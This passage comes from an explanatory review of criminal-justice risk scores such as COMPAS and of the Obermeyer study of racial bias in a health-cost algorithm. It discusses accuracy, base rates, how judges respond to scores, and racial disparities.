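Ranking people by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues compared rankings for two groups of offenders whom officials had scored on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a rival to COMPAS. When participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, they ranked people about as well as statistical models did. With ten more facts, on subjects such as drinking, work and schooling, the models improved but the participants barely did. In one group, of 1,954 people on probation, 9 percent later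 returned to jail or prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of these people, compared with 50 percent expected in a random half. The riskiest half included 74 percent when ranked by the LSI-R and 80 percent when ranked by the researchers' own model. The differences were smaller in the other group (57, 62 and 66 percent).

Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic, telling Scientific American that people who make these predictions for a living have experience that their participants lacked. But professionals may learn little from experience if nobody tells them the outcomes. Lin and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which algorithms beat judges and correctional officers. Sharad Goel, who worked on the 2020 study, gave a plausible explanation for the original result in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm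 Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), saying that even non-experts can compete with an algorithm when someone tells them what to focus on.

### Rules with one or two inputs

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in their descriptions of defendants. It was right 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was nearly identical to COMPAS in both accuracy and bias.

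The company, equivant, pointed out that COMPAS predicts risk from six inputs, not 137, but a two-input formula still does as well. The company also objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their short scale on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is because it fits quirks of that sample. A formula with only two inputs can do little of this, though. Lin and colleagues trained a similarly simple model on 6,214 Broward defendants and tested it on 1,000 others, and it was right 68 percent of the time.

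A stronger version of the objection is that both simple models had an advantage in Broward because researchers had fitted them to data from there, and nobody had done that for COMPAS. Another county might need to fit its own model. Wang and Han (2023), who studied interpretable recidivism models, suggest that such models may be more accurate when developers train them separately for each place and keep them up to date.

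The company's last point was that equal accuracy confirmed COMPAS's quality, since the score reaches the AUC of 0.70 that the field increasingly accepts as good. That may be true, but a county can apparently reach the same standard for nothing. A blog post titled *Recidivism* gives about the shortest rule possible:

- If the defendant has more than two prior offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

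The rule was right in 65.7 percent of the Broward cases that were not used to choose it. Other researchers have used age and prior offences to build slightly longer lists that a judge could memorise.

Simple rules can also produce racial disparities. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, because the Black defendants were younger (median age 27, compared with 33). They add that a simple model using age and prior offences is as unequal as COMPAS.

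The gains in predicting recidivism seem to have been modest since these results were published several years ago, although machine learning has advanced a great deal. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency. Logistic regression was right 65.6 percent of the time, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was right 73.7 percent of the time.

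The real gain from using a more complex model is probably nearer 2 percentage points than 8. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that usually gives much the same answers as logistic regression, reached 71.5 percent, so the low figure for logistic regression may reflect how Joshi fitted it. Among people who did not reoffend, all four models wrongly flagged Black people more often than white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points.

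### How COMPAS uses age

The short rules may do so well partly because COMPAS itself depends heavily on age. The weights are secret, so Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the formula from Broward's raw scores. People who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest possible value on every other input should have the lowest raw score for their age. In a plot of raw score against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore show what age contributes by itself. Under the formula in the company's guide, this edge would be a straight line.

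COMPAS scores fall with age, but more slowly as people get older. The general score falls by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent score falls by 0.205 points a year until about 22, and by 0.026 a year after 48. The medium band for general recidivism is 0.6 points wide in the guide's composite norm group, so ten years of aging can lower a young adult's general score by almost the width of that band.

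This creates a problem for ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were more likely to get a higher score than similar white defendants. The regression behind that claim put everyone from 25 to 45 in one age band, so it treated a Black defendant of 27 and a white defendant of 33, the median ages of the two groups, as equally old. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone would make the younger defendant's score 0.34 points higher. Such differences could easily have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

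Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age component and used several methods to predict the rest of each score from criminal records. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2 to 3 percent. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

The evidence weakens ProPublica's claim without refuting it. In the simplest model, adding race cut the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 points. If half the defendants were Black, an average racial difference of about 0.2 points, a third of the medium band, would produce a reduction of that size. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the inputs about drugs, work and schooling, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. ProPublica's false positive rates do not depend on the regression, so this evidence does not affect them.

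### Scores that look wrong

After Rudin and colleagues subtracted the effect of age from the COMPAS scores, criminal records explained surprisingly little of what remained. COMPAS may rely more on questionnaire answers about work and drugs, or some of the scores may be wrong. The researchers list people in Broward County who had long criminal records but low scores for violent recidivism. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored in the lowest decile.

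They argue that such scores should be possible only if staff entered something wrongly or left it out, because only age and age at first arrest can lower the violent score. This is too strong, since the guide's imaginary man of 51 has five arrests for violent or weapons offences and still scores 3. Some of the people on the list may therefore be older. It is harder to explain how someone with 22 arrests could score in the lowest decile.

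In at least one case, a parole board denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. The prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, noticed the error on his form only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

Nobody knows how common such errors are. If staff got 1 percent of answers wrong at random, about 22 percent of defendants would have at least one mistake among the 25 items behind the general score. Many of these mistakes would be too small to change a defendant's decile, but the defendant has no way to tell whether one did.

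### Open formulas and trade secrets

The vendor defends secrecy with the usual argument for intellectual property, that COMPAS took years of research and a company may not invest in such work if competitors can copy the result. In the 2016 Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use the score despite the secrecy.

Rudin and colleagues accept that this argument is reasonable in general but think it fails here, because academics are willing to build equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. Rudin (2018) argues more broadly that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should design models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. In *Letter to White House*, Garrett and Rudin say requiring transparency in criminal justice would cost nothing.

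The evidence mostly supports using simple, published formulas. Extra inputs improved the ranking of defendants by risk in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so the shortest rule will not always be the best. But the models that used those inputs well were logistic regressions, and a county could publish their weights too. An open formula lets a defendant or lawyer recalculate the score, though it doesn't prevent typing errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a score much simpler than COMPAS, and the man was later accused of killing a bystander after his release.

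Some writers would hold the users of algorithms accountable for results instead of requiring full disclosure. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* responds that setting terms for what a government buys is different from regulating the whole market. A county could require an open formula for the tools it buys without requiring one from banks or shops.

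A better argument for COMPAS's long questionnaire is that it asks about problems a probation officer can help with, such as drug use and unemployment, while nobody can change a defendant's age or past convictions. Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which people whose risk scores fell went on to have fewer arrests. This supports asking the questions, but it doesn't justify hiding how the answers affect the score.

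### Why most flags for violence are wrong

ProPublica found that only 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged for violence had a violent arrest within two years. A more open formula would not help much, because the main difficulty is that violent arrests are rare. About 11 percent of defendants had one, which is odds of 0.12. Among flagged defendants the odds were 0.25, roughly double, so the flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2.

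Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how high this ratio must be for a given share of flags to be right. If p is the base rate and α is the share wanted:

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − p)/p

For half the flags to be right, the first term is 1, and the ratio must be at least the odds against the outcome. With a base rate of 11 percent, it must be about 8. Pollanen puts the rate of violent felony arrests before trial at 2 to 5 percent in most places, which makes the task much harder. The last two columns below use a ratio of 4.3, Pollanen's estimate for COMPAS when only the high band counts as a flag:

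| Base rate | Ratio needed for half of flags to be right | Flags that would be right | People detained per violent offence prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 3% | 32 | 12% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 8% | 12.5 |

Even 4.3 is probably generous. It comes from a Broward file in which 17.3 percent of people had a violent arrest, a rate that Pollanen attributes to a broad definition of violence. A likelier reason is that ProPublica's violent file wrongly leaves out people whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences. Many of them probably had high scores, so leaving them out would make the flag look more selective than it was.

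The formula is a standard result in probability, and it applies to judges' hunches as much as to software. Rescaling a score does not help, because it leaves people in the same order. A county could raise its threshold until most flags were right, but it would then flag very few people and miss most of the violence. The problem does not show up in the AUC, which does not change with the base rate. Pollanen estimates that if a score has an AUC of 0.70, about 70 percent of its flags might be right when half of people have the outcome, and about 10 percent when 3 percent do.

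These base rates may be too low, because they come from people whom judges released, and the people they detained may have been more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even if the true rate were 6 percent instead of 3, the ratio would have to be about 16, while published estimates for current tools run from about 2 to 6.

The 50 percent target is also open to dispute. A county willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would need a risk of only 25 percent, but a flag that is right 12 percent of the time doesn't meet that threshold either. The people it flags still have about four times the average risk, which might justify closer supervision even if it cannot justify jail.

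Heavy policing could make flags even less reliable for some groups. Pollanen imagines two groups with the same 3 percent rate of violence and a score that counts ten markers, such as earlier arrests. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second, because police watch the second group more closely. A flag is then right 64 percent of the time in the first group and 11 percent in the second. The example assumes that violent people have the same markers in both groups, so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

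Pollanen recommends telling judges how weak the evidence is. At a base rate of 3 percent, for example, judges would learn that when a report labels someone a high risk for violence, the label is right about one time in nine.

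## What happens when judges are given risk scores?

ProPublica showed that COMPAS made different kinds of errors about Black and white defendants, but its data did not show what judges did with the scores. A biased score affects a judge's decisions only if the judge uses it. Researchers have since studied judges in several states, mostly with tools other than COMPAS. The scores usually changed decisions less than their supporters had hoped, and racial gaps mostly stayed the same or grew.

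### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails the other 30. Police later rearrest 14 of the 70, or 20 percent. We can't observe what the other 30 would have done if released, so we don't know how many of them the judge was right to jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the label, which here is whether a defendant was rearrested, exists only for people the judge released.

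Researchers can go wrong if they remedy this by assuming that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because judges also see things that the records leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If the judge jailed the 30 because they made threats in court, their true risk might be 40 percent, while released people with similar records had a risk of 20 percent. A researcher who assumed 20 percent would wrongly conclude that the judge had no skill at picking out dangerous people.

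A judge's decision can also depend on more than a prediction of reoffending. A judge may think a person is unlikely to reoffend but still send them to prison, believing that the crime deserves it.

Judges' decisions can match risk scores even if the scores didn't influence them. If a judge releases 80 percent of the people whom a tool rates low-risk, the scores may have affected those decisions, or the judge may have released the same people anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare judges' decisions about similar defendants with and without the score.

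### The simulated gains

The most optimistic figures come from a 2018 simulation of pretrial release in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers. They trained a gradient-boosting model on past cases and estimated what would happen if it made the release decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

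The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers used this to get round the selective labels problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge, who sees similar people, releases 80. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm scored as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the researcher knows what all of them did because they were all released. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail.

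This works only for defendants whom at least some judges release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test different assumptions about what the judges had seen.

The extra defendants the strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest people. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

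The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. From 758,027 decisions, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occur would improve results. It is less clear whether a court should replace all of its judges' decisions, because that depends on how it weighs jailing people against the harm they might do if released.

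### Kentucky: a score with a recommendation

Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 to July 2013 gave defendants points for facts such as earlier failures to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score. It also recommended against setting money bail (money a defendant must pay to leave jail) for anyone at low or moderate risk, but judges could still decide otherwise.

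Judges often did not follow the risk-score recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the pretrial release rate rose by 4 percentage points after the reform, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

The reform changed bail decisions more than it changed release rates. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which began to carry a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk cases, which did not. Relative to high-risk cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges set no money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. Some of the people spared money bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, which may partly explain why the release rate changed so little.

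Judges had been able to see the scores before June 2011, so the recommendation itself may have caused most of the change. Albright (2025), in a later version of the paper, tests this by looking at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk:

1. After the reform, judges were 12.7 points more likely to spare people just below the line from money bail than people just above it.
2. Before the reform, the difference was already 6.5 points, because the people above the line had a worse label and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points, on a base of 16 percent.
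3. Some judges may not have looked at the scores until the law made them do so. At the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, the difference was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges were already using the scores in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9).
4. Allowing for the other 20 percent, the recommendation alone added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

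Albright thinks recommendations protect judges, because if a judge follows one and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the legislature that wrote it. Obviously low-risk cases support this idea. Judges learned nothing new from the score when a defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, but the share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

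A second Kentucky programme shows how much more can change when judges don't make the decision. It automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

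### Virginia: scores at sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia added two risk scores of its own to its sentencing guidelines. One was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. The other let judges give longer sentences to high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that both scores affected sentences, but that the first did not achieve the state's goal.

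They first compared people who scored just below a cutoff with people who scored just above it, because these groups should be almost identical except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be behind bars as a result of their sentence, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative got one.

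The cutoff comparison cannot show whether the policy reduced imprisonment overall, so Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia adopted the scores. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on imprisonment and sentence length was close to zero because judges were more lenient with people who had low scores and harsher with people who had high ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges choose better whom to imprison. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

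Stevenson and Doleac considered three explanations. One was that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. They found no support for this, since imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that the score predicted reoffending poorly. Even their own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, although it separated many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

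Their best-supported explanation is that judges did not want to imprison the people with the highest risk scores. Young people get higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully complied with the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points and their sentence length by 53 percent, both relative to older defendants. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12 percent.

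A judge can know that a man of 19 is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40, so it would be odd to call this a failure of judgement. Policymakers face the same choice, according to the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), because strict adherence to the scores would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

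Sentences for sex offenders fell overall after Virginia adopted the second score, even though it could only recommend longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, much as Albright suggests the recommendations did in Kentucky.

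These averages also hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia's sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges' use of the scores varied widely and that their attitudes to them were quite divided.

### A randomised trial

The strongest research design is to choose at random which judges see a risk score, or in which cases they see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count only one field trial of this kind that has tested a score's effect on judges' decisions. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed that trial, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. It used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine risk factors.

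Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time when the judge saw it. But showing the PSA made no significant difference to how often the judge imposed cash bail on people who would not have reoffended, or to how often the judge mistakenly released people without cash bail who then reoffended. The 70 percent agreement is weak evidence that the PSA influenced decisions, since many of them might have been the same without it.

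The trial rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30 percent of cases. If the cases were split evenly between the two arms, the margin of error on the difference between the arms would be about 4 percentage points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a change as large as the rise in Kentucky's release rate.

Older studies without random assignment look more favourable. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 of them and found an odds ratio for incarceration of 0.63 after courts adopted a tool. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to 39 percent, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi understate the reduction when they call it small. The estimate still calls for caution because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places often adopt a risk score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer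 people, so the change measured by a simple before-and-after comparison includes the effects of that wider effort.

### Why the field results are smaller

The New York simulation assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions, but in Kentucky and Virginia judges made them, and they departed from the recommendations so often that most of the possible change did not happen.

Overriding a score could improve a decision if the judge knew something that the score did not reflect, but judges usually seem not to. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override a pretrial algorithm. When they did so, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random.

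The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), an earlier version of the paper. They seem to have been better at identifying relevant details. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was very small, and it would be risky to base a training programme on what they did.

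Differences between the tools are another reason the results vary. The New York researchers used a model with many decision trees, fitted to local data, while Kentucky and Dane County used scores that add up points for a short list of factors. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the Dane County trial and found that following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made alone, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This appears to conflict with the result on overrides, but the two studies examined different algorithms and different judges, and whether judges should follow a score depends on how good the score is.

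The simulated gains may also be too high. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges, too, are reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults, even where the law requires them to consider only risk. If so, some of the New York decisions that look like bad predictions were deliberately lenient, and a better forecast would not have changed them.

### Racial gaps

Adopting a risk score will not necessarily lead a court to treat Black defendants worse, even if they have higher scores on average, because judges without scores also treat racial groups differently. In the New York simulation, both racial disparities and crime fell. No field study described here found a comparable improvement.

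The most direct evidence on COMPAS comes from *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, for which Bahl, Topaz and colleagues collected more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced the score. People with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than similar people had been before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely. Since many people had low scores, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants. It fell further for white defendants, who had lower scores on average, so the racial gap in confinement widened.

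Confinement rates can fall for both Black and white defendants while the gap between them grows. In a hypothetical case where the rate fell from 40 to 34 percent for Black defendants and from 30 to 20 percent for white defendants, the gap would rise from 10 to 14 percentage points. That result might please someone who cares most about reducing the number of Black people in jail, but not someone who cares most about equal treatment.

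The Broward result is an association, so other changes in the county's courts between the two periods could have contributed to it. It is also unclear how the scores would have influenced sentences, since the county used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions.

In Virginia, Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, but Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the nonviolent score changed racial disparities across the state. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants relative to white defendants. In the courts where judges responded most to the score, the disparity grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

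Kentucky made the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, yet Albright found that the recommendations helped white defendants more, mainly because judges with more Black defendants in their courts were less likely to follow the recommendation to avoid money bail. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose that 30 percent of low-risk defendants avoid money bail in each of two counties. One county has 80 white and 20 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges respond to a new recommendation by raising the rate to 50 percent. The other has 20 white and 80 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges ignore the recommendation. Across both counties, 46 percent of the white defendants now avoid money bail, compared with 34 percent of the Black defendants.

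Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in more racially mixed places. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the racial comparison out of its main results, so that comparison deserves less confidence than the overall effect on bail.

In the Wisconsin trial, the PSA had no significant effect on errors for any racial group, though dividing 1,891 cases by race makes the estimates even less precise. Spencer Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles also found little evidence that risk tools had a disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but few of the studies were high quality.

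The evidence suggests that risk scores have left racial gaps roughly unchanged in most places and widened them in some, notably where judges relied on the scores most or where only some judges followed them. It is uncertain how much any of these gaps widened. The argument that scores narrow racial gaps is still based on simulations in which judges cannot overrule the algorithm.

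## What did the Obermeyer study find, and what caused the disparity?

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health score disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted medical bills, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They could identify this cause because they had much more information about the score than outsiders had about COMPAS. Outsiders never saw the full COMPAS formula, and ProPublica had the scores and public arrest records but not the questionnaire answers or the weights.

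### What the researchers could see

The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues studied all the primary care patients in risk-based contracts, under which a health system loses money if its patients' care costs more than expected. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 yearly records for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. All were insured, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

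For each record, the researchers had the insurance claims the algorithm used, the score it produced, and the patient's diagnoses, test results and bills from the year the score was meant to predict. They also knew which outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published alongside the study in *Science*, Ruha Benjamin points out that most analysts cannot examine the inner workings of a commercial algorithm like this, so they cannot identify how it produces unequal results. The researchers did not need the manufacturer's permission or help, and had no contact with it until they had finished.

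Because medical records are confidential, the researchers released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the patterns in the real one. Barenstein could find ProPublica's cutoff mistake because ProPublica had published its actual data, but outsiders cannot check the hospital's records this way.

Other evidence suggests that the result was not limited to one hospital. The manufacturer confirmed it on its own national data, and *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that models trained on spending data from a public national survey inherit the same bias.

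*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract published nine months before the full paper, says the algorithm reached over 70 million people. The figure of 200 million Americans sometimes given for this algorithm is an industry estimate for the whole class of similar tools.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm's calibration on two outcomes. They checked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, and then whether their care cost the same. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe looked at the same outcome but disagreed about which statistic to use.

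At the 97th percentile of risk scores, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

The researchers also compared blood tests and blood pressure readings, because a count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor and does not show how severe each illness is. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier medical research to calculate that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 percent, respectively. These two figures are less certain than the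 test results because they are extrapolated from other groups of patients.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores. In fact, their scores were slightly higher on average:

| Yearly average | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
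| Medical costs | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Black patients accounted for 12 percent of the yearly records but 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. But they also had 58 percent more chronic conditions, and their scores were too low for that amount of illness. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have missed this and might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

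### Where the 46.5 percent figure comes from

The study's best-known number is that without this disparity, the Black share of patients above the automatic threshold would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated it with a simulation:

1. Start with everyone whose score is above the 97th percentile.
2. Compare a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it.
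3. If the white patient has fewer chronic conditions, give that place to the Black patient.
4. Repeat until the white patient who would lose the next place is as ill as the Black patient who would gain it.

At that point, the hospital would require the same degree of illness from both groups. Each swap replaces a white patient with a Black one, so the simulation could only raise the Black share, and the informative result is how many swaps it took.

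Some later works, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, mistakenly attribute the 46.5 percent figure to training the algorithm on illness instead of cost. The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract says only that "remedying this disparity" would produce the increase. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7 percent of the patients in its top group were Black.

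An invented example shows why the two figures differ. Suppose a programme has five places, and the score gives them to four white patients with 1, 2, 5 and 7 chronic conditions and one Black patient with 6. Three Black patients with 8, 4 and 1 conditions and two white patients with 9 and 3 fall below the threshold.

The simulation first replaces the white patient who has one condition with the Black patient who has eight. It then replaces the white patient who has two conditions with the Black patient who has four. The swaps stop there because the next white patient has five conditions and the only remaining Black patient has one. Black patients now have three of the five places.

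If the hospital chose the five sickest people, two would be Black. The white patient with nine conditions would get a place ahead of the Black patient with four. The simulation can't give that white patient a place, because it only moves Black patients above the threshold and white patients below it. In the real data, there were about seven times as many white patients as Black patients, so many sick white patients were probably below the threshold too.

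The simulation also uses the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas a retrained score would have to predict that number from the previous year's claims, which no score could do perfectly. The 46.5 percent figure therefore indicates how unequally the score treated patients near the threshold, but it is a poor forecast of whom a better score would select. At 46.5 percent, Black patients would be more than six times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically.

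### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

When Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with costs instead of illness, the disparity nearly vanished. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was close to calibrated for cost, the outcome its developers had chosen, though it slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. It would probably have passed an audit against cost alone.

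The bias arose because the algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose that a year's care costs $2,500 per condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $10,000, so an algorithm that predicted costs correctly would give them the same score. The hospital's figures were close to these. Patients near the automatic threshold had similar costs regardless of race, but Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8, so spending per condition was roughly a fifth lower for Black patients.

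Even a perfect forecast of next year's costs would not solve this problem, because it would still rank patients by cost, and Black patients would have to be sicker than white patients to reach the same rank. A court that uses arrests as a proxy for crime may face a similar problem.

Black patients cost less at a given level of illness, but the table shows that they cost $902 more on average because they were considerably sicker. On these figures, their extra illness added roughly $2,700 a year to their costs, and lower spending at the same level of illness reduced them by $1,800.

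The $1,801 gap probably overstates how much less care Black patients received for the same disease. A simple count of conditions gives obesity and cancer equal weight, and at this hospital, obesity was more than twice as common among Black patients while cancer was slightly less common. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap fell to $1,144, so more than a third of the original difference reflects which conditions people had. The remaining $1,144 is better evidence of unequal care, and the blood tests support that conclusion because they do not depend on counting conditions.

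The cost gap is also an average, and it is less certain for the sickest patients. Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), a college exercise that uses the synthetic dataset, reports that the gap is fairly stable among people with five or fewer conditions, who are the vast majority. Above five conditions, it varies widely in both directions because there are few such patients and their costs differ a lot.

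Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests they got less planned treatment and more treatment once an illness had become serious, a pattern that care management programmes try to prevent.

### Why the spending differs

The hospital's data show the spending gap but not its cause. Lack of insurance cannot explain it, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two broad possibilities. One is poverty, which can make it hard even for insured people to get to a doctor. The other is that race affects care more directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, or patients' distrust of doctors.

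National studies find a similar gap. *Trends in Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures Among Senior Medicare Fee-for-service Enrollees* (Baik, Baye and McDonald, 2023) used a sample of Medicare records from 2007 to 2020. Before adjustment, spending on Black seniors was 30 to 40 percent above the average for everyone. After adjustment for health, age, sex, location and a measure of poverty, it was 11 percent below spending on white seniors. The pattern was similar to the hospital's, with lower spending on procedures, scans and tests for Black seniors but 55 percent higher spending on dialysis.

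The difference in spending seems to come from how much care people receive rather than what each treatment costs. In *US Health Care Spending by Race and Ethnicity, 2002-2016*, Dieleman, Murray and colleagues found 18 significant differences between racial and ethnic groups in spending on particular types of care, and each matched a difference in how much of that care people used.

If poverty explained most of the gap, the gap should shrink when researchers compare Black and white people with similar incomes. The evidence for this is weak:

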